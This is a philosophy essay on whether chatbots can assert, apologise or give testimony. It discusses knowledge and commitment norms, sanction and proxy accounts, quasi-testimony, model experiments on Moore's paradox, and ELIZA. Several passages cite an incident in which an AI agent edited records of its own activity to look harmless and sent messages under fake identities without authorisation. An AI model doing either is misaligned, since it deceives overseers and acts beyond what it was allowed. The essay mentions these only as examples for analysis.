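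They also argue that apologies require beliefs about oneself, and that a chatbot prints "I" only because its training text is full of the word. People who hear someone else say "I am angry" do not conclude that they themselves are angry. This is a fair reason not to assume that a chatbot's "I" expresses a belief about itself, but it is less convincing for agents that keep a record of what they have done. The agent in the AISI incident altered the traces of its own earlier activity, which required it to distinguish them from other people's.

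Their moral argument is stronger. Apologies repair relationships because the person apologising recognises the other person's standing and can commit to behaving differently. Magnus and colleagues point out that many chatbots start each conversation afresh, and that even if one does better after apologising, it may not have had a change of heart. Memory tools and long-running agents weaken the first point but not the second. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, justified or not. A person who did this might be polite or deferential, but their apologies would carry no weight.

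Pretending that the apology is real doesn't help much either. Visitors can learn something about the museum by treating "The museum closes at six today" as an assertion, but Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending a chatbot has apologised usually tells people nothing about the world and only encourages a fantasy about the chatbot. They allow an exception for a system that apologised more for serious mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, because users could then learn from its apologies how badly things had gone. A visitor who has arrived at a locked museum would find it useful to learn that the closing time was wrong, why it was wrong, and whether the same mistake could happen tomorrow, but a chatbot could explain all of this without saying "sorry".

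## Assertion as a practice with norms and sanctions

Suppose a museum attendant tells a visitor that the museum closes at six, and the visitor arrives at half past five to find it locked. The attendant promised nothing, but the visitor can fairly ask why the attendant said it, and will probably be slower to believe the attendant next time. Many philosophers think that such reactions help to show what assertion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* distinguishes normative accounts, which treat norms as essential to asserting, from descriptive accounts, which do without them. If a normative account is right, a chatbot can assert only if the relevant norms apply to it.

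### When a speaker may assert something

The best-known proposal is the knowledge norm, which Timothy Williamson defends. It permits speakers to assert only what they know. One argument for it uses the case of a woman who holds one ticket in a very large lottery. The draw has taken place, but she has not seen the results. It seems wrong for her to announce "My ticket did not win", even if that is true. A norm that required only truth would allow her to say it if it were true. The knowledge norm forbids it, since long odds alone do not seem to give her knowledge.

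Vollet (2020) lists truth, belief, justification and warrant among the alternatives to knowledge as the standard for assertion, and notes that some philosophers think the standard varies with context. Others set it so low that a speaker may sometimes assert something they consider less than 50% likely.

Suppose a chatbot prints "The museum closes at six today" because an old web page gave that time. The museum has since changed its hours and then changed them back, so the output is true. It meets the truth norm but probably breaches the knowledge norm, because it is right only by luck. It meets a justification norm if the page was a reasonable source, and it can meet a belief norm only if the chatbot has beliefs.

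All of this assumes that a norm applies to the output. A thermometer can give a wrong reading without breaking a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* explains the problem by comparing assertion with chess. Moving two pieces of wood counts as castling only if the rules of chess are in force, and players put them in force by deciding to play. Nobody makes a similar decision about assertion. Chess players also rarely disagree about the rules, whereas philosophers have argued for decades about which norm governs assertion.

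A norm of assertion might be in force because a community accepts it, because it belongs to the nature of assertion, or because of something inside each speaker. If the norm depends on a community's acceptance, the community could perhaps extend it to chatbots. If it belongs to the nature of assertion, we have to know whether an output is an assertion before we can apply it. If it depends on something inside the speaker, researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether the norm applies. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever propose asking of each candidate norm whether a machine could follow it, which first requires an account of what following a norm is. Cappelen has also argued that standards vary so much between contexts that "assertion" does not pick out a single kind of act.

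### Commitment to defend or retract

Other accounts concern what a speaker takes on by asserting something. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, traces one version to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who started from affidavits. A person who swears an affidavit accepts a penalty if it is false. Peirce thought everyday assertions work the same way, except that the usual penalty is some loss of the speaker's reputation for truthfulness. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly asks people who assert something in public to stake some reputation on it.

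Shapiro objects that accepting a penalty does not explain why asserters owe reasons. A detective who says "I'll eat my hat if Smith isn't guilty" has accepted a penalty, but can answer a request for evidence with "Just wait and you'll see".

Robert Brandom's account builds in the obligation to give reasons. On his view, asserting something has two effects, which last until the speaker takes it back:

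- **Responsibility.** If someone raises an appropriate challenge, the speaker has to support the claim, deal with the challenge or retract.
- **Authority.** Hearers may repeat the claim and, if someone challenges them, pass the job of defending it back to the speaker.

Suppose a visitor reads a chatbot's message, "The museum closes at six today," and repeats it to a friend who has heard that it closes at five. The visitor says that the time came from the chatbot. The friend asks the chatbot how it knows, and it fetches the timetable and quotes it. This exchange fits Brandom's account. But if the friend opens a new conversation, a chatbot without memory has no record of the earlier statement and cannot take it back. An attendant who forgot making the statement would still be answerable for it, but it is unclear whether the chatbot is answerable in a similar way.

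How well a chatbot defends its outputs therefore does not settle whether it has taken on a commitment. John MacFarlane imagines a speaker who admits having no answer to good objections but stands by the claim. We would still call this person an asserter, and Shapiro replies for Brandom that the speaker has an obligation to defend the claim and is failing to meet it. Shapiro also notes that people who assert things lightly and retract them whenever anyone objects may lose their authority. A chatbot that drops correct answers under pressure behaves the same way.

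*Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* rejects Brandom's version and treats the commitment as an obligation to ensure that what one says is true. A museum can meet this obligation by keeping its timetable up to date, but a chatbot with no access to the timetable could do little to meet it.

### Deciding whether to say what one believes

The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a different doubt in 1973, in a passage that Iwan Williams and Bayne quote. He described a machine that seemed to make assertions, but added that the word "assertions" needed heavy scare quotes. Our concept of assertion, he wrote, depends on "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". An attendant who believes that the museum closes at six can say so, say "five" or keep quiet, whereas a clock shows whatever time its mechanism has reached.

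To meet this condition, a chatbot would need something like a belief and some control over whether its words match that belief. There is evidence for the first requirement. Williams and Bayne describe a 2024 study in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity, in two models of the LLaMA family, that tracked whether statements were true. When the researchers altered this activity, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa.

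Control is harder to show. If a model gives the highest probability to "six" but the random draw produces "five", the output differs from what the model represents only by chance. The agent in the AISI incident is a better candidate for control, because it served its purpose by editing the record of its own activity to make that activity look harmless.

### The sanction argument

Butlin and Viebahn offer an account of what puts the norms of assertion in force for a speaker. In outline, they argue as follows:

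1. Assertion is a social practice that norms govern.
2. Only those for whom the norms are in force can take part in it.
3. The norms are in force for a speaker only if others can sanction the speaker for breaking them.
4. Others can do this only if they keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker.
5. Losing credibility is not bad for current chatbots.
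6. So current chatbots cannot assert.

They think that chatbots meet the tracking requirement, since users can learn how accurate and consistent a chatbot is. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to this tracking, because human judgements of credibility shape a model during post-training. That sensitivity is limited, because a deployed model's parameters stay fixed. If the museum's visitors stop believing the chatbot, the model doesn't change unless someone retrains it.

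To show that tracking and sensitivity are not enough for assertion, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a feedback button, which people press when a reading is wrong. After, say, ten presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to their feedback. Yet it seems wrong to say that it has asserted anything, or that the tenth press punished it. Butlin and Viebahn attribute this to its having no interests that a loss of credibility could damage. They suggest that having interests probably requires either being conscious or caring about some feature of oneself or one's surroundings.

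Williams and Bayne point out that the thermometer lacks more than interests. It cannot explain or defend its readings, switch between stating, asking and pretending, or understand what it displays. They think that if it gained these abilities, people would be less confident in denying that it was at least partly asserting something. Isolating the role of interests therefore requires an example that lacks only interests. A chatbot may come close, but whether chatbots assert is the point in dispute.

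### Children, anonymous speakers and withdrawn models

The table applies the three conditions to five cases.

| Source of the words | Do others track its credibility? | Is it sensitive to this? | Is losing credibility bad for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-calibrating thermometer | Yes, with the button | Yes, it recalibrates | No |
| Toddler | Loosely | Hardly, but it learns from correction | Disputed |
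| Writer of an unsigned note | Not beyond the note itself | Perhaps, which may be why it is unsigned | Yes, if anyone finds out who wrote it |
| Museum's chatbot | Yes | Mainly in training | No clear sign |
| Agent that needs someone's approval | Yes | It can change its approach | Bad for its task, at least |

Williams and Bayne say that losing credibility is not bad for young children in any robust sense. If so, the sanction argument implies that toddlers do not assert either. Some philosophers would accept that, and Williams and Bayne class toddlers as proto-asserters. But a toddler who says "tummy hurts" and is not believed may go without help. Losing credibility harms this child, even though the child has no concept of reputation. The sanction condition therefore needs to specify whether losing credibility must only leave the speaker worse off, or whether the speaker must also mind losing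 it.

Anonymous speakers seem to be a counterexample. If someone leaves an unsigned note falsely saying that the museum's fire door is blocked, nobody can trust the writer less in future, but the writer has still asserted something. Shapiro's distinction between being liable to a sanction and someone being in a position to impose it helps here. On this reading, the condition requires the speaker to be the kind of being that is liable to sanctions, even if nobody can impose one for a particular falsehood.

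Consequences alone therefore do not amount to sanctions. Developers retrain unreliable models and sometimes withdraw them, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update. Withdrawal need not be a penalty, since manufacturers also recall faulty toasters. Retraining resembles recalibrating a thermometer, and it produces a model with different parameters, so it may improve a successor without the original losing anything. Withdrawal would be bad for a model only if the model had an interest in staying in use, or in something that depended on it, whereas the company clearly has something to lose.

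The argument is harder to sustain for agents with goals. In the AISI incident, the maintainer's distrust of the agent's code hindered what the agent was trying to do. If caring about one's surroundings just means working persistently to change them, some agents may already meet the third condition. If the outcome has to matter to the agent in some further sense, the agent's behaviour does not show that it matters in that sense. Butlin and Viebahn give no account of interests that would decide between these readings.

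### Respect between conversational partners

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) thinks that objections like Bernard Williams's can turn into disputes about words. Someone could grant that machines never decide or believe anything, call their outputs "quasi-assertions", and insist that people learn from them in the same way as from assertions. Almotahari replies that people learn from the two differently, because human speakers at their best cooperate with their hearers.

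On this view, cooperation requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to speak accordingly. Respect here means taking something into account rather than admiring it, as when a boxer respects an opponent's left hook, an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Someone who receives respect in a joint activity that depends on cooperation but gives none is free-riding. So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, users would owe it to them in return. But users can close a browser tab while a chatbot is replying without owing it the explanation or apology they would owe a person they walked away from in mid-sentence. Almotahari concludes that chatbots lack discursive respect and therefore cannot assert.

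The conclusion is narrow because Almotahari reserves "assertion" for a cooperative way of passing on knowledge, and accepts that very young children do not assert in this sense. Chatbots might still pass on knowledge as some animals do, by signalling reliably.

The inference from "users owe chatbots nothing" to "chatbots have no respect for users" is also questionable. Almotahari suggests that disrespect in conversation can make a person feel small but cannot harm a chatbot in this way. That difference alone could explain why users owe chatbots nothing. A chatbot might be disposed to give weight to a visitor's goal and to act on it, and the visitor might still owe it no consideration because nothing they do could wrong it. Almotahari answers that a disposition that created no obligation to reciprocate would not play the same role as discursive respect. But the speaker's disposition to get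 the closing time right for the visitor is enough to explain how the visitor is helped to learn it, and the speaker's capacity for hurt feelings seems to add nothing to that explanation.

Almotahari then argues that chatbots do not understand what it is for an English sentence to be true. Understanding winning in chess involves knowing how to let that aim guide one's moves, and understanding truth likewise involves knowing how to let it guide one's assertions. Almotahari thinks that a system without discursive respect lacks this knowledge. However, researchers can study what models know about the norms of assertion without first deciding whether models respect anyone.

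### Moore's paradox in twelve models

Zheng and colleagues tested models on Moorean sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The models accepted such sentences much more often when the speaker, Robin, was reading the first half from a classroom worksheet than when Robin was making an ordinary assertion. In the same classroom scene, Robin could also say "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where the first half was not on the worksheet. Compared with ordinary assertion, models that reasoned first accepted this sentence 4 percentage points less often in the classroom, and models that did not reason first accepted it 10 points more often. The models were therefore responding mainly to which words Robin was reading, not to the classroom.

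To find out whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about the speaker, the researchers used the rational speech act framework. This is a mathematical model of a listener who asks what a speaker would say in each possible situation. In simplified form, it has three equations:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × T(s, u)

S₁(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / N(u)

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

Here s is a situation, u is an utterance, and P(s) is how likely s was beforehand. The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. L₀ is a literal listener, who considers only whether u is true, and T is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if not. S₁ is the speaker, and A is 1 if the speaker may say u in s and 0 if not. N is the number of situations in which u is true, and the speaker prefers utterances with a smaller N because they are more informative. This form of S₁ assumes that all situations are equally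 likely. L₁ is the listener who reasons about the speaker.

Zheng and colleagues start with four situations:

| | Is the gate closed? | Robin's evidence | Robin's belief | What Robin is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Yes | Closed | Closed | Asserting |
| Moore's case | Yes | None | None | Asserting |
| Stubborn disbelief | Yes | Closed | Open | Asserting |
| Reading aloud | No | Open | Open | Reading "The side gate is closed" |

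Robin can say that the gate is closed, that it is not, that she does not know, or the Moorean sentence. Suppose she may say anything true. In Moore's case, "closed" has a weight of 1/3, because it is true in three situations. "I don't know" and the Moorean sentence are each true in two, so each has a weight of 1/2. The chance that she says the Moorean sentence is then

(1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 37.5%

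So a speaker who cared only about being truthful and informative would often say something absurd. A norm of assertion prevents this by setting A to 0. The norm can be either "assert only what you have evidence for" or "assert only what you believe", since Robin has neither evidence nor belief.

The evidence norm and the belief norm differ on stubborn disbelief, which Zheng and colleagues compare to the state of someone who has seen a glass walkway pass its inspections but still expects the glass to give way. The evidence norm allows this person to say "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is", and the belief norm does not. Neither norm applies to reading aloud, because reading aloud is not asserting. Under the evidence norm, a listener who hears the Moorean sentence should consider only stubborn disbelief and reading aloud as explanations.

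The researchers then expanded the set to 12 situations, drawn from explanations the models had suggested. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each situation and, separately, how likely each situation was given what Robin had said. Most models followed the belief norm as speakers, but as listeners they often accepted situations in which, by their own ratings, Robin would never say the Moorean sentence. This happened in 2% to 34% of such situations without reasoning, depending on the model family, and in 27% to 58% with reasoning. Three of the 12 models were fully consistent without reasoning, but only one was with reasoning.

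The mismatch suggests that the models do not work out what the Moorean sentence means from their own picture of how speakers behave. But the researchers did not ask people the same paired questions, so it is unclear how consistent people would be, especially about stubborn disbelief, which philosophers disagree about too. Larger models may also do better.

### Knowing a norm and being bound by it

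The models evidently know a good deal about the norms of assertion, even if some of it is textbook knowledge, but knowing a norm is different from being bound by it. A chess commentator who puts a knight on the wrong square while explaining a game knows the rules but has not made an illegal move, and a tourist can break a speed limit without knowing it exists. Butlin and Viebahn object that chatbots have nothing to lose, not that they misunderstand the rules, so a perfect score on tests of Moore's paradox would not answer them.

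A more direct test would use a chatbot's own statements instead of Robin's. After it prints "The museum closes at six today", a researcher could ask what probability it assigns to this. If it answers "about 40%", the two turns together come close to a Moorean sentence. A chatbot that withdrew the statement because of this conflict would be following the norm, and visitors would have more reason to rely on it. Whether the first statement broke a rule or was only a faulty output, like the thermometer's, would still depend on what makes the norm apply.

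## Proxy assertion, quasi-assertion and proto-assertion

If visitors stop believing a museum's chatbot, the museum's reputation suffers, but the chatbot may lose nothing. So perhaps the museum asserts "The museum closes at six today", and the chatbot only delivers the assertion. This is the proxy view, one of three attempts to place chatbots between full speakers and mere instruments. The second treats a chatbot's outputs as quasi-assertions, which people hold to much the same standards as assertions. The third treats the chatbot as a proto-asserter, which has only some of a speaker's features or has them only in part.

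### Speaking through someone else

People often act through others. *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) gives the examples of a landlord who sells a property through an estate agent and a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) applies the idea to machines. In Nickel's example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour and leaves the brand and the price to her. Lisa has to talk to people in the shop and adapt to what it sells. But if someone asks why she bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one who has to answer.

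Nickel divides the authorship of machine speech in the same way. When Google Maps gives directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, perhaps nobody has thought of that series of sentences before, so their content comes from the software. But software cannot take responsibility for what it produces, so Nickel attributes the force of the words to the person or company that deploys it, or to nobody.

Nickel still requires the machine to shape the content, respond to evidence and relevance, and be capable in principle of insincerity. A thermometer does not qualify because it adds too little to its message, and neither does translation software, which only passes on what other people have written. The machine needs no mind to be insincere. If a coffee company paid engineers to make a car's navigation system send drivers past its shops while presenting the route as the fastest, Nickel would call the directions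 insincere by design.

Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* says that the principal must authorise the spokesperson, and that the audience must understand how such arrangements work and know that this person has the authority to speak. The spokesperson's words then commit the principal as if the principal had said them, even if the principal is asleep at the time. If President Nixon's spokesman passed on a denial that both men knew to be false, Nixon would be the liar.

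On Ludwig's account, an organisation can sincerely assert something that none of its members believes. He imagines a chess club that will meet in the library if the location, the time and the facilities are all suitable. Each third of the members objects to a different one of these, so a two-thirds majority approves each one. The club can sincerely announce that all three are suitable, although no member thinks so, because sincerity here requires only that the members are jointly committed to acting on the announcement. Similarly, a museum can sincerely assert that it closes at six if its staff are committed to keeping it open until then, even if none of them has any belief about today's closing time.

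Green and Michel ask what the proxy must be able to do. In one of their examples, a tax official writes to tell someone they still owe Missouri $198. The state's tax rules already commit it to demanding the money, and the official puts that demand into words. The official has a purpose in writing, but need not have Grice's further aim of getting the taxpayer to recognise that purpose. This matters for chatbots because the evidence that they have this further aim is weak.

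A proxy still needs objectives of some kind, and the automatic system that fines speeding drivers has none. Green and Michel therefore imagine RobotCops, robots that patrol the roadside, question drivers and choose between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They think the best explanation of this behaviour would attribute beliefs and objectives to the robots. A RobotCop could then assert and warn on the police department's behalf, as long as it stayed within the department's existing commitments. Williams and Bayne describe a wider version of the proxy view, from the philosopher Chirag Arora, with requirements weak enough that talking clocks also qualify.

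### The museum sentence in three deployments

The proxy view works best for the museum's own chatbot. The museum has authorised it to give opening hours, and visitors who use it on the museum's website know that the hours it gives are the museum's.

Mistakes are harder to deal with. Ludwig thinks principals may disavow anything that exceeds their spokesperson's authority. In 2017, for example, the White House spokesman Sean Spicer said that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons, and people did not take the administration to be committed to this. If the chatbot prints "five", the museum could likewise say that it had authorised the chatbot only to repeat the timetable. But visitors cannot see the chatbot's instructions, so they cannot tell when it has exceeded them. Nickel foresaw this problem in an example where a ticket-selling system misses a recent price rise and the company then denies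 that the system's sales are binding. The museum's excuse would be weaker if it knew about the mistake and did not correct it, since Ludwig thinks silence often counts as endorsement in such cases.

Now suppose the visitor asks a general-purpose assistant instead. The museum has not authorised it to say anything. The developer has released it to answer questions, but has no position on when this museum closes. The user is asking the question and so is hardly the one answering it. One might say that the developer vouches for the assistant in general, as a manufacturer vouches for a thermometer. But a manufacturer does not vouch for the particular reading that someone's daughter has a temperature of 38.2 °C, a contrast that Freiman and Miller (2020) discuss in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*

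If the assistant has just fetched the museum's web page, it is more like a messenger. Freiman and Miller describe a constable who asks after his wife through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour, and gets back the answer "She's fine". The paperboy is responsible only for passing the message on correctly. The assistant may similarly relay what the museum asserted on its website, but that does not make it the museum's spokesperson. Williams and Bayne consider general-purpose chatbots' lack of a clear principal a potentially fatal problem, because these chatbots are the main reason for thinking that chatbots might assert things at all.

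In the remaining case, a user asks an agent to email a friend about the museum, and the agent writes that it closes at six. If the user reads the draft and sends it, the user has asserted that the museum closes at six. If the agent sends the email without the user reading it, the user has authorised a message but not that specific claim. Green and Michel's account does not clearly cover this, because the user had no earlier commitment about the closing time for the agent to put into words. On Ludwig's account, a principal can give someone the power to create new commitments, as with a power of attorney. But he requires the audience to know about the arrangement, and the friend may think that the user wrote the email. If the agent adds "I will remind you tomorrow", the friend will expect a reminder from the user, who may not know about the promise.

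Some agents have a freer role. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents that deliberate on behalf of their users to save them time. Such an agent may have to answer arguments that its user has never heard. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) warn that the use of AI may lead to individuals being held responsible for claims they never asserted.

### Scripts and discretion

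Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn see a dilemma for the proxy view even when there is a clear principal. Someone who reads out a script for another person is a conduit and makes no assertion of their own. Someone free to interpret the principal does make assertions, about what the principal believes. That person needs the abilities that any asserter needs, and others can sanction them for misrepresenting the principal. So a chatbot is either a conduit or has to meet all the requirements that the proxy view was supposed to avoid.

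Ludwig describes both kinds of spokesperson a little differently. He thinks even a spokesperson who reads from a script performs a speech act, which he calls asserting on behalf of another. But she does so sincerely only if she believes she is saying what the principal wants said, so a chatbot that has no beliefs could not do it sincerely. For spokespersons who choose their own words, he separates the gist of what they say from the details. When the US State Department's spokeswoman Marie Harf said in 2015 that she thought there were "a few stages" to defeating the Islamic State, the administration asserted that its plan had stages but did not assert anything about what Harf thought.

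The museum can accept that its chatbot is a conduit when it gives closing times, because visitors still get an assertion and know that the museum made it. Williams and Bayne object that the proxy view overlooks how much more a chatbot does than a recorded announcement. This is a good objection to the view as a description of chatbots, but not to the claim that the museum has asserted the closing time.

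The dilemma is more serious when a visitor asks whether an exhibition would frighten a four-year-old. If nobody at the museum has considered this, the chatbot has no view of theirs to convey, so either the chatbot asserts its answer or nobody does. Nickel's story makes this difficulty easy to miss because Lisa, who is eight, can also make assertions of her own. If she tells the shopkeeper that the shelf is empty, the assertion is hers, not Bart's.

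### Quasi-testimony

Freiman and Miller do not look for a principal. They use "assertion" and "testimony" interchangeably, and define quasi-testimony by the design of the machine and the standards that apply to its output. A linguistic output of a machine is quasi-testimony in a given context if and only if:

1. people have designed and built the machine to produce this output in a way that an audience experiences as sufficiently similar to testimony; and
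2. the output conforms to an epistemic norm, such as a standard of accuracy, that derives from the norm for human testimony in that context or is sufficiently similar to it.

Freiman and Miller's main example is an airport loudspeaker. Passengers learn about a gate change in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. They therefore reject Nickel's requirement that the machine be capable of insincerity, although some machines do meet it. A call centre's "your call is third in line", for instance, may give whatever number the designers think will keep people waiting. The electronic sign at the museum's entrance is clearly quasi-testimony. The timestamp on a photograph also counts, because people read the digits as a statement of when the photograph was taken. The photograph itself does not count, since it is not linguistic. A measurement that needs interpretation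 does not count either.

The definition is harder to apply to a chatbot. Nobody designed the chatbot to produce this particular sentence about the closing time, so the design condition has to cover outputs of a general kind. It is also unclear whether an output must meet the norm or only be subject to it. If it must meet the norm, a closing time that the chatbot made up is not quasi-testimony, whereas an attendant who makes one up has still asserted it. If it only has to be subject to the norm, false outputs can count, which fits Freiman and Miller's remark that a timestamp may be false. They think users hold machines to such norms through "quasi-trust", an expectation about what a machine ought to do, not just a prediction from its past performance.

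Green and Michel doubt that "quasi" is needed if the computer's announcement really is an assertion. They also think the loudspeaker argument begs the question against anyone who doubts that machines have intentions, because it assumes that an announcement with the same function must be the same speech act. Freiman and Miller use "quasi" to mark four differences between machines and people. Machines do not make playful assertions, they keep to the contexts they were programmed for, they lack moral worth, and they make different kinds of mistakes. For example, one man's credit card company automatically charged him $81 billion for a tank of petrol, which no human clerk would have done.

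Freiman and Miller expected these differences to last as long as machines were digital and ran on code. The first two have largely gone, since chatbots now joke and move between subjects without being programmed separately for each. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) proposes a new category, AI-testimony, for systems that converse. An output counts as AI-testimony if it has propositional content, if a machine generates and delivers it with no other human directly involved, and if people perceive it as similar to a human's. None of these conditions involves a norm, so an invented closing time can count as AI-testimony just as a correct one can.

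### Toddlers and chatbots

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions: informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's function, chatbots switch between what look like different speech acts, and they defend and retract what they have said. Williams and Bayne also take seriously the objections that chatbots lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other minds, or a suitable relation to the norms of assertion. But they think most of these objections show only that chatbots partly have the relevant feature.

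They compare this with learning to walk. A child who can take a few hesitant steps is no longer just a crawler but is not quite a walker. Similarly, a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day seems to be doing something like asserting. A toddler may also say "dino!" at pictures of dinosaurs with only a confused idea of what a dinosaur is, and may need an adult to explain that another picture shows a rhinoceros. The proxy view does not fit this case, since the toddler is not speaking for a parent.

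Chatbots may also partly understand some things. A blind person can grasp something of what "red" means from how it relates to other concepts, and a model trained on text might do the same. Concepts such as addition or a gene depend less on the senses, and many models now process images and sound as well as text. Philosophers already disagree about whether animals have beliefs and intentions, and about whether delusions are beliefs. Many prefer an answer between yes and no.

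| Feature of assertion | Toddler who says "zoo!" | Museum's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Has seen the animals, but knows few words | Uses the words well, but has never visited a museum |
| Beliefs and intentions | Has at least simple ones | Has internal states that work somewhat like them |
| Grasp of other minds | Still developing | Does well on many tests, though researchers dispute what they show |
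| Norms | Has a rudimentary grasp and learns from correction | Mostly follows them, but lasting changes require retraining or memory |

Williams and Bayne say that chatbots and toddlers have different mixtures of the features of assertion, and that toddlers are plausibly closer to full assertion overall. The mixtures differ so much that a listener learns little from hearing either one called a "proto-asserter". A toddler usually knows first-hand whether there was a trip to the zoo but may not be able to describe it, whereas a chatbot can describe a trip that never happened. A listener has to know which features are missing to decide how far to rely on either.

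### Whether speech acts come in degrees

Green and Michel doubt that anything can be partly a speech act. They call promising, asserting, appointing and betting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". They criticise Nickel for saying that machines meet his conditions "to a substantial degree" without settling whether they perform speech acts. Williams and Bayne reply that this view would require a precise point in childhood at which a non-speaker becomes a full speaker. They find it more plausible that the abilities develop gradually.

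Both sides could be right, because abilities can come in degrees even if acts do not. A beginner at chess has only some of a good player's abilities, but each legal move they make is fully a move. Even if acts do not come in degrees, there may also be borderline cases in which nothing settles whether someone has performed one. Green and Michel therefore do not have to claim that children start to assert at a precise moment.

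Their claim is most convincing for promises and bets. When a bet is over, the loser either owes the money or does not. Someone who says "I'll try to remind you" has made a whole promise to do something easier, rather than part of a promise. Assertion is different if, as Brandom thinks, it brings several responsibilities. If a chatbot can have responsibilities at all, saying "The museum closes at six today" might give it some of these, such as defending the claim when the visitor questions it, but not others, such as answering for it the next day. "Asserting in part" would then have a clear meaning, though only on accounts that define assertion by the responsibilities the speaker takes on.

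### What happens as systems improve

On the proxy view, a more capable system makes a better spokesperson, but it is also harder to attribute everything it says to the principal. As the museum lets its chatbot answer more kinds of questions, the museum will have thought about a smaller share of the answers in advance. The museum could give the chatbot broad authority to commit it, but it would then have to stand by statements it could not foresee.

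The proxy view is least useful when a capable agent acts without authority. In AISI's 2026 incident, an agent sent messages under fake identities without AISI's authorisation. The messages were therefore not AISI's assertions, and the proxy view provides no other principal. Green and Michel leave open whether machines can perform speech acts in some other way. Their account implies a sudden change, because a system can start to assert for a principal when it acquires objectives, but not just by becoming more accurate.

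Freiman and Miller hold that greater accuracy makes outputs meet the relevant norm more often but doesn't change what kind of outputs they are. A museum's sign and its chatbot can both produce quasi-testimony, even if only the chatbot can explain its answer. Freiman and Miller would reconsider the category if machines became conscious in a way that gave them moral worth, or if the other differences disappeared.

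Williams and Bayne's view allows a system to progress unevenly toward full assertion. Memory could let a chatbot answer for last week's statements before it has any interests that a loss of credibility could harm, and a robot might gain a better grasp of physical objects without becoming more truthful. However, Williams and Bayne do not specify how many features full assertion requires, or which ones matter most. Two people could therefore agree that assertion develops gradually, and on everything an improved chatbot can do, but still disagree about whether it fully asserts.

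## How readers supply meaning

A visitor who reads "The museum closes at six today" in a chat window usually takes it as something somebody told them. This may be an illusion, because nobody has told them anything. The visitor may know this and be pretending, as people do at the theatre. Or the visitor may be right, because on some theories a system has beliefs and intentions whenever the best interpretation of it includes them. These three explanations need different kinds of evidence, and only the first implies that the visitor has made a mistake.

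### ELIZA and the illusion of a speaker

The worry about illusion goes back to ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. In its best-known role, DOCTOR, it parodied a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords and turned the user's words into a question, or used stock phrases such as "In what way?" Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

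Mallory doubts that Weizenbaum's secretary was deluded when she asked him to leave the room while she used DOCTOR. If she had believed the program was an intelligent being, she would have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. More plausibly, she just wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters. The anecdote doesn't settle whether she thought DOCTOR understood her, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think a diary understands them.

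Bender and her colleagues argued more generally in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" that people interpret machine text the way they interpret each other, by working out what a speaker has in mind. In a passage quoted by ACM Queue, they warned that the tendency "to impute meaning where there is none" can mislead researchers as well as the public.

In *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, Bender (2021) explains why this tendency is so hard to resist. When a computer seems to speak our language, Bender says, "we're actually the ones doing all of the work". In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched simple shapes move around attributed personalities to them and made up a story. Language gives readers much more to interpret than moving shapes do, and readers are already used to imagining the minds of absent authors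 whom they cannot ask what a sentence meant.

One of Bender's examples shows that readers can supply the force of a text even when a person wrote the words. Bender searched for "urgent care nurse line" to help an older relative, and Google displayed snippets from web pages. One number was only for enrolled patients, and another turned out to be for questions about benefits. The people who wrote the pages meant something by their words, but they were not answering Bender's question. Bender took the words as an answer because of Google's layout and a reader's expectations, and waited on hold for the wrong service.

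If people would sense a speaker whether or not there was one, their sense of a speaker is poor evidence that a chatbot means anything. It is not evidence that the chatbot means nothing either, since people also sense a speaker when they read letters from their friends. An illusion need not involve a false belief, as two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them the same. *Pragmatics beyond humans* describes something similar in research on human–machine communication, where users recognise that they are dealing with a machine but often perceive it through human-like features such as its voice. Bender could therefore be right that readers cannot help sensing a mind behind the text, even if Mallory is also right that most of them do not believe in it.

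### The poem on the beach

Literary critics were arguing about text without an author long before chatbots. In their 1982 essay *Against Theory*, Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined retreating waves leaving a Wordsworth poem in the sand. As Bewes summarises their view in *What if?*, either nobody intended the poem and the marks only resemble words, or some agent did intend it, perhaps the sea itself or the poet's ghost. Knapp and Michaels held that a text's meaning simply is what its author intended, so a reader who finds the poem meaningful has already supplied an author, perhaps without noticing.

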